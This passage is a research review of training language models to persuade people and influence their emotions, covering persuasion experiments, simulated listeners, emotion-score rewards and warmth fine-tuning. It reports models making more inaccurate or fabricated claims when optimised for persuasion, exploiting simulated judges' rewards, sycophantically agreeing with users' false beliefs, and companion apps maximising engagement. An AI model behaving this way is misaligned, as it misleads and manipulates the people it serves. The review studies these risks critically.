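Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. In the others, they told it to present facts and evidence, tell stories, show that similar people agree, appeal to the participant's moral values, draw out the participant's views before arguing (deep canvassing), use devices from parliamentary debates, or choose freely among these.

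The prompt to use facts and evidence moved opinion the most, 27% further than the basic prompt. The next best prompt moved opinion 1.37 points further than the basic one. Prompts to use moral appeals or deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt, although both techniques come from research on political persuasion. These results are averages over many models, and the ranking may differ for any one of them.

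To find out why facts worked, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in each conversation. Prompts that produced more claims also persuaded more. The correlation was .76, though this estimate is imprecise (95% interval .05 to .99), and each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. Across all conditions in the three experiments, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion. The researchers conclude that current models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information, and that models could exceed even elite human persuaders because they produce it almost instantly.

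However, the number of claims seems unlikely to explain the reward model's success. On the open-source models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about a third of a point of the 2.32-point gain. Perhaps the reward model selected claims that were more relevant to what the participant had just written. The number of claims was also not randomly assigned, so the 0.30-point estimate may partly reflect other differences. For example, a prompt that calls for evidence may also make a model sound more expert.

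### Whether false claims persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues then had a version of GPT-4o with web search score 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Its scores correlated at .84 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. With the prompt for facts and evidence, the share of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%, even though the prompt specified high-quality facts. That version was also 12.53 points less accurate than its predecessor. Using the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.22 points. Training them to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.89 points and left their persuasiveness about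 the same.

A language model makes more inaccurate claims when a developer combines the most persuasive options. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness, based on their conditions. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for an average condition, and by 26.5 points among participants who initially disagreed. They contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in an average conversation. Participants therefore saw six or seven inaccurate claims on average, instead of about one.

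False claims might cause the extra persuasion, since a model can always invent convincing evidence. Or they might be a side effect of making so many claims, if a model that has to produce 22 in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model in one condition to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary prompt for facts, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points and its persuasive effect fell by 0.73 points, though the fall was not significant. Across all conditions, more inaccurate claims also didn't predict more persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims.

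This evidence favours the second explanation, but the test was weak. The instruction to fabricate made the model only slightly less accurate, so we can't infer from the result how persuasive a thoroughly dishonest model could be. False claims misinform the people who believe them under either explanation, but if they are a by-product, a developer should be able to filter most of them out and lose little persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this.

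### Preference pairs from before-and-after ratings

Preference optimisation can train a model on reported changes of opinion without a reward model. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tried this with a dataset from Anthropic in which people rated a claim before and after reading an argument for it. They first made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 compliant enough to accept requests for persuasive writing, then fine-tuned it on the claims and arguments, and finally trained it on pairs of arguments in which one had shifted people's ratings more than the other.

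To build the pairs, they subtracted each initial rating from the final one. They matched different arguments for the same claim and kept a pair if their rating changes differed by more than two points. The argument with the larger change became the winner. For instance, if a reader's support for car-free city centres rises from 3 to 6 after argument A, while another reader's stays at 5 after argument B, the changes are 3 and 0, so A wins.

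The training method is a variant of direct preference optimisation called identity preference optimisation. For each pair it calculates

gap = log(p_new(A) / p_start(A)) − log(p_new(B) / p_start(B))

where p_new and p_start are the argument's probabilities now and before this stage. The penalty is (gap − 1/(2τ))², and the developer sets τ. Direct preference optimisation always rewards a wider gap, but this version aims for a fixed one. If τ is 0.5, the target is 1, which the model reaches when argument A has become 2.7 times as likely relative to B as it was at the start.

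Dalmiere and colleagues then recruited 835 people in the United States and randomly assigned them to five groups. Each person read ten texts about issues such as whether to keep the penny in circulation, and rated their agreement before and after each text. The models used some personal details about each reader to tailor the texts.

| Source of the texts | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
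| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Compliant starting model | 0.103 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model after preference optimisation as well | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Fine-tuning on arguments increased the effect by 0.30 standard deviations (d = 0.30), which was statistically significant. Preference optimisation, the last stage, added 0.03, which was not significant. With about 175 people in each group, that second result is compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of nearly a quarter of a standard deviation. Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the last stage useless.

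The pairs may be part of the problem. If each change in the dataset comes from a single reader, as the way the pairs were built suggests, then argument A may have won only because its reader was easier to persuade. O'Keefe's objection that ratings can identify persuadable readers instead of persuasive messages would then apply to measured changes too. Dalmiere and colleagues offer another explanation, that the model had already learned most of what it could from the same dataset during fine-tuning. They also chose the training settings by asking another model whether the outputs were coherent or gibberish, which did not select for persuasiveness.

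Imitation worked for Dalmiere and colleagues but not for Hackenburg and colleagues, perhaps because their models started from different points. The Llama models in Hackenburg's UK experiment had last been trained on conversations, whereas the step that made Dalmiere's model compliant had trained it to imitate web pages. Fine-tuning may therefore have helped partly by getting it to write short arguments again. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't select the dataset's most successful arguments for fine-tuning, so their gain doesn't show that imitating successful arguments works better than imitating ordinary ones.

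The GPT-4 result is a reason for caution about the whole study. GPT-4 had a persuasive prompt and the same personal details, yet its texts moved readers no further than neutral ones did. In contrast, GPT-4o's short messages in the UK moved opinion by about seven points. In a follow-up analysis, GPT-4 also beat the neutral text by an estimated 0.127 for a reader with a middling initial opinion, which is hard to reconcile with two nearly identical averages. The researchers did not preregister the study by publicly recording their plan beforehand.

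### Likes as a cheaper signal

Asking thousands of people for their opinion twice is expensive, so researchers have also looked for evidence of persuasion in existing data. Dalmiere and colleagues describe an early example by Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), who started with 180 million promotional tweets. They found 1.57 million pairs by the same author that appeared close together in time and had similar meanings but very different numbers of likes. The tweet with more likes was the winner, so no raters were needed. One model then wrote explanations of why the winners had done better, and a smaller model learned from these explanations how to make a text more persuasive. According to Dalmiere and colleagues, the smaller model outperformed models such as GPT-4.

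Matching the tweets removes some differences in likes that have nothing to do with content. Two tweets by the same charity in the same week go out to roughly the same number of followers, whereas a celebrity's tweet would get more likes than a charity's regardless of what it said. Other differences remain, because one tweet may appear at a busier hour, or an early burst of likes may lead the platform to show it to more people.

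A like also doesn't show that a reader changed their mind. Many of the people who like a tweet about cataract surgery already support the charity, and readers who are persuaded may not click like. Likes measure approval among the people who saw the tweet, which is useful to a company that wants attention, but a charity that wants new donors would have to check whether tweets with more likes bring them in.

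### Rewarding the belief of a simulated listener

With a simulated audience, a developer can measure as many changes of belief as they want. In Cheng and You (2025), *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, one model plays a sender who argues for a claim, and another plays a receiver who chooses one of seven positions, from strong opposition to strong support. Reinforcement learning trains only the sender, whose reward is the number of steps the receiver moves towards the claim.

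The design borrows from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how a sender can influence a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal. Suppose a foundation thinks there is a 30% chance that the eye charity is effective and will fund it only if the chance is at least 50%. With no evaluation the charity gets nothing, and with a perfect evaluation it gets funded 30% of the time. But the charity could commission an evaluation that always gives a good report if the charity is effective, and gives one three times in seven if it isn't. Good reports then arrive 60% of the time, and after one the chance that the charity is effective is 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%, which is enough for the foundation to fund it. The charity therefore gets funded twice as often as under a perfect evaluation, even though the foundation knows how the evaluation works.

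Real arguments are much less tidy than this, and the simulated receiver is only roughly rational. Cheng and You trained a small sender, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on about 2,700 cases from online debates and earlier persuasion research. After three rounds of messages, the trained sender had moved the receiver by 0.38 steps on average, compared with 0.21 before training. The shift also grew for two receivers from other developers that weren't used in training, from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 steps for Mistral and from 0.80 to as much as 0.87 for Qwen.

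The result depends heavily on the receiver. The untrained sender moved Mistral by 1.34 steps and the original receiver by 0.21, so replacing the receiver made far more difference than training the sender did. A developer who doesn't know which receiver responds more like a person can't tell whether the trained sender would noticeably move people.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, tried to make the listener more realistic. In their simulation, PersuArena, the listener has a hidden reason to resist, such as a firm belief, a threat to their identity, a dislike of pressure or mixed feelings. The persuading model has to discover this reason through conversation. Repeated pressure makes the listener more resistant, and an approach that fails more than twice stops working permanently.

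The reward follows the listener's state after every turn. The system copies the conversation and asks the simulated listener three yes-or-no questions, then discards the copy so that the questions don't affect the dialogue. They ask whether the persuader understands the listener's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal than before. For each question, the system takes the probability that the listener would answer yes minus the probability of no. The average of the three, B, lies between −1 and 1, and the reward for turn t is

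r_t = (B_t − B_(t−1)) / 2

If the average rises from −0.2 to 0.2, for example, the reward for that turn is 0.2. Over a whole conversation these rewards add up to half the difference between the last average and the first, so the persuading model gains nothing by drawing the conversation out. A larger reward at the end depends mainly on whether the listener accepts the proposal.

Trained this way, a model with 4 billion parameters won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios. The best result without the turn-by-turn reward was 35.8%, and the best untrained model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 25.8%. The trained model learned to ask first about the listener's concerns, then present detailed plans and ask for a decision.

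Liu and colleagues also found that the listener's reported state is a poor goal by itself. A model trained only on the turn-by-turn reward won full acceptance in 19.2% of scenarios and conditional acceptance in another 37.5%. When they doubled the weight of that reward and kept the one for acceptance, the model left the listener just as favourable as the best version did, but won full acceptance only 30.0% of the time.

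One of the three questions asks the simulated listener to rate persuasiveness, and another asks whether it feels understood. The reward is meant to track belief, but much of it therefore comes from a model making the kind of judgement that human raters make.

### Whether the gains carry over to people

None of these experiments with simulated audiences tested whether the trained persuader changes human minds. Cheng and You recruited 45 people to read 149 transcripts and judge how the simulated receiver had updated its position. The raters generally thought it had moved in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. But they were judging the receiver's response rather than their own, and the research on political messages suggests that people predict persuasion badly. Cheng and You also cite earlier work in which models' scores for persuasiveness did not correlate well with human judgements.

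Success against unfamiliar models is the main evidence that the trained persuaders learned something general. In PersuArena, a persuader trained with one Qwen model was tested with three listeners on a smaller set of scenarios. It won full acceptance from the original Qwen model in 52% of them, from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%. With each listener, it did better than the untrained models it was compared with. This makes it unlikely that training only exploited a quirk of the original listener. The persuader could still be exploiting mistakes that many language models share, since they learn about people from similar text. For example, if they all overestimate how much a detailed plan reassures people, a persuader could win them over with detailed plans that wouldn't reassure a human listener.

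Simulated listeners also weigh evidence differently from people. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, point to research showing that language models overestimate how rational people are. They propose giving the listener an equation for changing its mind, such as this one from the economist David Grether:

P(guilty | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | guilty)^β × P(guilty)^α

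If α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. For example, a juror might think there is a 20% chance that a defendant is guilty, then hear evidence that is four times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to 50%. A juror who underweights new evidence, with β at 0.5, reaches 33%, while one who underweights their initial belief, with α at 0.5, reaches 67%. The best argument may differ for each of these jurors, so a persuader that has practised only on the juror who follows Bayes' rule may do badly with the others.

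Cheng and colleagues built simulated trials from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and trained small models to play the prosecution. Models trained on a mixture of decision-makers changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only on Bayesian ones, even when GPT-5-mini was the listener. The researchers also compared simulated courts with real verdicts in 56,623 cases. Equations fitted to a judge's past verdicts matched the real verdicts about 4.7% to 9.1% better than a written description of the judge, at least with stronger models. This is some evidence that simulated listeners can be made more like people. However, predicting a verdict is easier than predicting how one argument will change someone's mind, and the fitted equations used information about the verdicts.

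Liu and colleagues describe transfer from simulated listeners to people as an open question. A developer could answer it for a particular model with an experiment like Hackenburg and colleagues', in which some people talk with the model from before persuasion training, some with the trained version and some with neither. The trained version's advantage may be smaller than in simulation, because people can get bored, distrust a chatbot or leave, and few simulated listeners do any of these. The experiment would still need far fewer people than training on human conversations, because people would be needed only to test the finished model.

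## Training on emotional response

Developers can train a model to influence people's emotions in much the same way as their beliefs, by rewarding it based on how people say they feel after a reply. But developers shouldn't expose people in distress to a half-trained model, so researchers have mostly had a language model play the user, or scored the text of the reply without asking how anyone feels.

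### A simulated user with an emotion score

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to comfort people in conversation. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, played every user. Before each conversation, it received a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. For example, it might play a woman whose sister has stopped speaking to her, and who asks how to restore contact but hopes to hear that she can stop trying.

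Each turn then has three steps:

1. The model in training writes a reply.
2. DeepSeek-V3 reasons about how the reply would make this user feel, writes out her "inner thoughts" and updates her emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100.
3. DeepSeek-V3 writes her next message to fit the new score, her persona and her goals.

The conversation ends when the user reaches her emotional goal, when her score falls to zero, or after ten turns. The reward for the whole conversation is

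r = e_T / 100

where e_T is the final emotion score. If the woman ends at 80, the reward is 0.8.

Training used 500 scenarios on topics such as academic stress and conflicts with other people. In some versions, the model had to write out its reasoning before each reply. The best of these raised the average final score on a separate test, the Sentient Benchmark, from 13.3 to 79.2, and cut the share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 from 76% to 9%. GPT-4o scored 79.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 82.4, so the small model did nearly as well on this test as much larger ones. It remained well behind in everyday chat, where its score rose from 37.8 to 62.1 but GPT-4o scored 80.9.

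Writing out the reasoning seems to have helped. Without it, the same training method reached only 61.7. Wang and colleagues report that models trained this way tended to settle on safe replies like "You're not alone".

The simulated user's character mattered even more. Wang and colleagues also trained models with a stricter user, who disclosed less and accepted 33% of the model's strategies instead of 52%. When trained with this user, the version without written reasoning scored just 19.8. Models trained with the easier user did better with difficult users too. This may be because a weak model rarely pleases the strict user, so it gets little reward to learn from.

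After training, the model's replies also contained far more praise and "deep empathy", while advice stayed rare, according to a classification by DeepSeek-V3. Wang and colleagues describe this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, though a user who wanted advice might disagree.

### What "verifiable" means

The V in RLVER stands for "verifiable", which usually describes rewards for correct answers in mathematics and programming. The correct answer to an equation doesn't depend on the program that checks it, but an emotion score of 80 can't be compared with any independent answer. Someone can check that DeepSeek-V3 gave reasons for the score and that they fit the persona and the conversation, but not that a woman in this position would score 80 rather than 40.

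If DeepSeek-V3 overestimates how much praise comforts people, training will teach the model to give more praise. The model's benchmark score will then rise, because DeepSeek-V3 also plays the user in the benchmark.

Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that the simulator's scores correlate strongly with the Barrett–Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established psychological questionnaire, and with ratings of empathy. These findings support using the scores to compare ordinary models. They give less assurance about a model trained to raise the scores, since some of the replies it learns may work only on the simulator.

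Wang and colleagues also argue that their reward is less open to exploitation than an ordinary reward model, which gives scores without explanation. Readable reasons do make mistakes easier to spot, but DeepSeek-V3 is also a learned model, so it may still be exploitable. They checked for one shortcut and found that their models had not raised their scores just by writing longer replies.

A test with a different simulation is more informative. Zhang and colleagues applied the RLVER method to another small model, Qwen3-8B, as a comparison for their own. In everyday emotional conversations, the simulated user's emotional state rose from 4.58 to 4.74 on a five-point scale, and the score for empathic appropriateness rose from 3.84 to 4.10. The method seems to produce gains outside the original simulation, though the emotional-state score had little room to rise. All of these scores, in both papers,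 come from simulated users and model judges rather than from people reporting that they felt better.

### Comparing alternative replies

An emotion score is also hard to interpret without knowing how the person would have reacted to other replies, because it depends partly on their mood beforehand. A furious customer, for example, may stay annoyed even after an excellent reply. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) address this in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* by comparing several replies to the same message. Their system, LUSTER, handles tasks such as finding and booking a hotel.

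At each turn, the model writes several alternative replies. A simulated user responds to each with its next message and one of seven emotions, which include satisfied, excited, neutral, dissatisfied and abusive. A positive emotion scores +1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −1. The "emotion advantage" of a reply is

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a user has just learned that the hotel she wanted is full, and the model writes four replies:

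| Reply | Her next emotion | Score | Emotion advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises and offers a similar hotel nearby | Satisfied | +1 | +1.41 |
| Asks whether she can change her dates | Neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Asks for her price range | Neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats that the hotel is full | Dissatisfied | −1 | −1.41 |

The average score is 0. The standard deviation is the square root of (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4, or about 0.71, and 1 / 0.71 is 1.41. Training makes the first reply more likely and the last one less likely. The two questions have no effect.

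The advantage of a reply that leaves the user neutral depends on the other three replies. If the other three had all satisfied the user, its advantage would be −1.73. If they had all annoyed the user, it would be +1.73. When all four replies get the same score, the comparison contains no information and the system discards it. The method also ignores how strong an emotion is, so a mildly dissatisfied user and an abusive one both count as −1.

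A simulated user may be perfectly satisfied to hear that her room is booked when it isn't. Feng and colleagues therefore also trained with a reward for completing the task. They compared versions of LUSTER built on a small Llama model in 3,000 simulated conversations each:

| Training | Tasks completed | Average user emotion (−1 to +1) | Missing or invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, without emotion labels | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% |
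| Imitation, with emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| The same, plus emotion reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| The same, plus task reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| The same, plus both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

Training on the emotion reward alone made the simulated user happiest but left the system worst at its task. On a Phi model, however, the same reward raised task completion from 47.5% to 49.8%, although invented and missing details became more common there too. Feng and colleagues suggest that models differ in how they exploit the reward.

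Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, also tested LUSTER and two other systems. They used a system to complete an assigned goal and then rated how they felt on a five-point scale. Ratings averaged 4.22 for LUSTER with both rewards, 4.05 for the version trained without emotion labels or rewards, and 3.86 for an older emotion-aware system. Participants thought LUSTER had given them everything they needed in 90.9% of conversations, compared with 87.8% and 82.6% for the other two.

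Feng and colleagues had fewer than 100 usable ratings per system, and they report a statistically significant advantage for the fully trained system only over the older system. The version without emotion training also lacked the reward for completing tasks, so even a clear win over it would not have shown that the emotion reward caused the difference. In the conversations with people, the fully trained system asked clarifying questions more often (72.7% against 53.1%) and closed warmly more often (22.2% against 10.2%). People may have liked the questions because they led to the right hotel.

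### Separating empathic answers from other answers

In *Empathy-R1*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to answer long Chinese posts by people seeking psychological support. The model first learned from 200 examples to work through the writer's emotions, their causes and what the writer wants before planning an answer. Reinforcement learning then gave it one point for using this format and one for a good answer, both based on the text rather than on a user's reaction.

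A reward model decides whether the answer is good. It converts the post and the answer into lists of numbers and calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and lower the more they diverge. In training, it saw each post with a professional counsellor's answer and with a worse one. The worse answer might respond to the wrong emotion, consist of stock sentences or belong to a different post. The penalty was

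max(0, similarity to worse answer − similarity to counsellor's answer + m)

where m is a margin that the researchers choose. If m is 0.2 and the similarities are 0.6 and 0.7, the penalty is 0.1. It reaches zero once the counsellor's answer leads by 0.2.

This trains the reward model to recognise an answer that fits the post, which isn't quite the same as an empathic one. The model can easily reject a stock sentence or a reply to someone else's problem on relevance alone. Telling a counsellor's answer from a cold but relevant one would be harder, and none of the three kinds of worse answer clearly provides that comparison.

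Yao and colleagues also give an answer the point only if its similarity passes a threshold. The model writes four answers to each post, and training compares their rewards, as in LUSTER. If all four pass the threshold and have the right format, their rewards are equal, and the model learns nothing about which would comfort the post's writer most.

Twenty members of the public, aged 15 to 60, ranked anonymous answers from six models to a sample of 100 posts, considering fluency, understanding of the writer's problem, comfort and practical suggestions. On posts from the new dataset, Empathy-R1 came first 44.3% of the time, and the untrained Qwen model was next at 16.3%. That is 2.7 times as often, although Yao and colleagues write "nearly four times" in their conclusion. On posts from an older dataset, Empathy-R1's lead was smaller, at 37.5% to DeepSeek-R1's 28.0%.

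The rankings show that outside readers liked the answers. The people who had written the posts did not rank the answers, and nobody reported feeling comforted. Yao and colleagues used automatic measures to find out which part of the training had helped, mostly by counting how many words an answer shared with human ones. The rankings therefore don't show whether the reward model made readers like the answers more.

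### Training models to sound warm

A developer can also make a model more comforting without using a reward, by training it to imitate warm replies. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested how this affects the accuracy of a model's answers in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). They used a language model to rewrite chatbot replies from real conversations with people in a warmer style, then fine-tuned GPT-4o, two Llama models, a Qwen model and a Mistral model on the rewritten conversations.

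According to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the instructions for the rewriting were to reassure the user, validate their feelings and sound like a trusted friend, while keeping every factual detail the same. If the rewriting followed those instructions, it added no errors for the models to imitate.

Ibrahim and colleagues then asked the original and warm models questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked its marking against people's. The warm models made more errors on all four sets:

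| Questions | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. This was a large change, about 60% relative to the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models and conditions, since the average increase is below 10 points on every question set.

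The researchers also added a sentence about the user to each question, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately." The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. The gap narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it, which is surprising if one considers flattery the main danger.

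Warm models were also more likely to agree with a user who was wrong. Their error rate was 11 points higher than the original models' when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), a user says he thinks Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model's reply states that Hitler killed himself in Berlin. The warm model's reply includes an invitation to explore an "intriguing piece of history" and a statement that many people believe in the escape.

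### Whether warmth was the cause

Fine-tuning can damage a model for reasons unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, and were consistently below the warm models'. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but their error rates were still 6.99 points higher after adjusting for length. The researchers report signs of the same trade-off between warmth and accuracy when they only instructed a model to be warm.

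These checks make warmth the most likely cause, although Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold styles may differ in other ways. Their explanation is that people often soften or avoid unwelcome truths when they want to be kind. A model trained on human writing may therefore associate a warm tone with agreement, so that strengthening either one also strengthens the other.

The problem largely didn't show up on standard, broad tests of knowledge and mathematics, where the warm models did about as well as the originals, apart from the smallest Llama. Wang and colleagues report that their best RLVER model's score in mathematics barely fell, from 77.8 to 76.6, and that its programming held up. But Ibrahim's warm models could have passed a similar check, so these results don't show that an RLVER model would correct a sad user's mistake.

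People in the warmth experiment only judged text. They confirmed that the new models' replies seemed warmer, but the questions came from test sets, and the sadness was expressed in a sentence added to them. We therefore don't know whether a sad person would have felt better after reading the warm reply, or would have believed the false part of it.

### Warmth without the errors

Accuracy can rise along with empathy if training rewards both. Zhang and colleagues' EmoLLM infers how a user is evaluating her situation before it replies. They trained it in two stages and measured its factual accuracy in four kinds of conversation. In the first stage, the model learned from examples, and its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 76.1% in medical conversations and by smaller amounts in the other three kinds. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded factual reliability alongside the predicted effect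 on the user. Accuracy in medical conversations rose to 91.9%, and in all four kinds it ended 1.0 to 6.9 percentage points above where it had started.

In the first stage, as in the warmth experiment, a model imitated emotionally attentive text and became less accurate. The second stage suggests that a developer can reverse the loss by rewarding accuracy directly. Zhang and colleagues say that part of the improvement is expected because accuracy was rewarded directly. LUSTER's results also suggest that such rewards help, since adding a reward for completed tasks undid most of the harm that the emotion reward had done to the small Llama model.

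This result is compatible with Ibrahim's, which concerns training for warmth alone. It doesn't directly test the same risk, because Zhang and colleagues used simulated users and didn't separately test sad users who hold false beliefs. The obvious next experiment would be to ask their model Ibrahim's questions, with and without the added sentence about feeling down.

### Training companion chatbots on real users

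Companies that run companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, don't need simulated users because they have millions of real conversations and can see which users stay. Chai Research, which runs one such app, published an early account of using such data in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), by Irvine, Boubert and colleagues.

Researchers trained a reward model on signs of engagement in conversations on a chatbot app, such as whether a user kept talking after a reply or asked the chatbot to try again. The app then used best-of-k selection, generating several candidate replies and sending the one the reward model scored highest. The researchers compared versions of the chatbot on groups of 10,000 new users. With GPT-J, a small model that is now long out of date, selection increased average conversation length by up to 70% and user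 retention by more than 30%.

This is much stronger evidence of an effect on people than RLVER or Empathy-R1 provides, because the company observed what real users did. But it isn't evidence of how they felt. Someone may talk for an hour because she is enjoying herself, because she is lonely, or because the chatbot keeps failing to understand her, and some companion apps use guilt to prolong conversations. Unlike a reward for conversation length, RLVER gives the model nothing for keeping the user talking, since the conversation ends after ten turns or once she reaches her emotional goal.

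Less is public about how companies train companion chatbots now. In *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), Chai researchers again compared models by how many users returned and how much they used the app, but a company doesn't necessarily train its models on the measure it uses to choose between them. Ibrahim and colleagues note that Replika and Character.ai design their models explicitly for friendship and romantic intimacy, that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants its models to have a "warm relationship" with users. These statements describe the character the companies want without specifying whether the reward came from a rater, a simulated user, a thumbs-up or the length of the conversation, and those rewards could produce very different companions.

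## Whether emotion makes a message more persuasive

A developer who trains a model to stir people's feelings may hope it will also change more minds. Emotional wording could affect readers of the charity's letter in several ways. They might rate draft A, about the grandmother, as more convincing than draft B's figures without becoming more willing to give. Their willingness to give might actually increase. Or sympathy might stop them from checking the letter's reasoning, so that they miss a flaw they would have noticed in a calmer text. Researchers have tested these effects separately, and the evidence is weakest on whether emotional wording changes what people believe and do, which matters most to the charity.

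### Changing the emotion but keeping the argument

Drafts A and B contain different information, so comparing them wouldn't show what emotion does. To keep the content the same, Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, used GPT-4o to change only how emotional an argument was. They used 250 pairs of arguments in English and German, most of them from parliamentary debates. Both arguments in a pair took the same side of an issue, but only one was emotional. GPT-4o wrote a calmer version of the emotional argument and a more emotional version of the plain one. Crowdworkers checked a sample of 50 rewrites and rated their similarity in content to the originals at an average of 4.5 out of 5.

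Groups of five people compared the arguments in each pair, in their original form and with one or both rewritten. They chose which argument was more convincing and which made them feel stronger emotions, and they could also call a pair equal. Their answers confirmed that the rewriting had generally changed the strength of their emotions as intended.

In the charity's case, a reader would compare draft A, the story, with draft B, the figures, and also compare a calmer version of the story with draft B. If she prefers the original story to the figures but the figures to the calmer story, emotion made the story more convincing. If both preferences are reversed, emotion made it less convincing. Chen and Eger never asked anyone to compare an argument with its own rewrite, because the answers might depend on whether people think emotion ought to count.

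Changing the emotion left people's judgements the same in about 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset. In the parliamentary debates, emotion helped about 8 percentage points more often than it hurt. In arguments from an English online portal, it helped in around 18% of cases and hurt in about as many. In a German collection on health, law, finance and politics, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%, perhaps because those topics often need factual evidence.

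Emotion may have had an effect even if a reader's judgement doesn't change. A reader who strongly prefers draft A may like its calmer version much less and still choose it over draft B. The balance between helping and hurting is also hard to interpret, because it depends on which original a reader preferred. A change in her choice counts as evidence that emotion helped if she preferred the emotional original, and that it hurt if she preferred the plain one. People answer such questions somewhat inconsistently, so some choices will change by chance, and emotion will appear to help wherever more readers preferred the emotional originals.

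Chen and Eger also didn't distinguish between emotions, although they cite earlier work on German arguments in which joy and pride were associated with more convincing arguments and anger with less convincing ones. Averaging over all emotions could hide such opposite effects.

Eleven language models judged the same comparisons. Most changed their judgements about as often as people did, and for most of them emotion also helped more often than it hurt. But the models were little better than chance at predicting which judgements would change and in which direction. A simulated audience could therefore estimate the average effect of emotion correctly and still choose the wrong draft.

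Telling a model to use emotional arguments is a less precise way to study emotion, because the instruction also changes other things about the text. In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) compared texts by 12 models told to use either emotional or rational arguments. The emotional instruction produced more words for anxiety and sadness, but also more words for certainty, insight and all-or-nothing thinking. The rational instruction produced more words for anger, and models told only to convince someone usually used the most words for anger. If emotionally prompted texts persuaded more people, their certainty could be the reason. The study did not measure the texts' effect on readers.

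### Emotion and faulty reasoning

If emotion makes people less critical, it should be especially useful to someone with a bad argument. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, tested whether emotional wording makes bad arguments harder to recognise. They took 200 short arguments from educational material, each with one of five flaws: a hasty generalisation, a personal attack, an appeal to popularity, a false cause or circular reasoning. Four language models then wrote 800 emotional versions, meant to evoke anger, disgust, fear, enjoyment, sadness or surprise. One of the original arguments was that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. The emotional version kept this flaw and added an invitation to imagine the joy of watching them play.

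Three people read each argument. They named the flaw if they saw one, chose the emotion they felt most strongly, and rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues scored the answers about flaws using F1, which is higher when people find more flaws of each type and name the type correctly more often. The score fell from 0.563 for the original arguments to about 0.48 for the emotional ones, a 14.5% drop. Readers saw some flaw in about 91% of the originals and 86% of the emotional versions. Emotional wording made it harder to identify the flaw, but readers usually still noticed that something was wrong. Ratings of convincingness rose by only 0.04 standard deviations.

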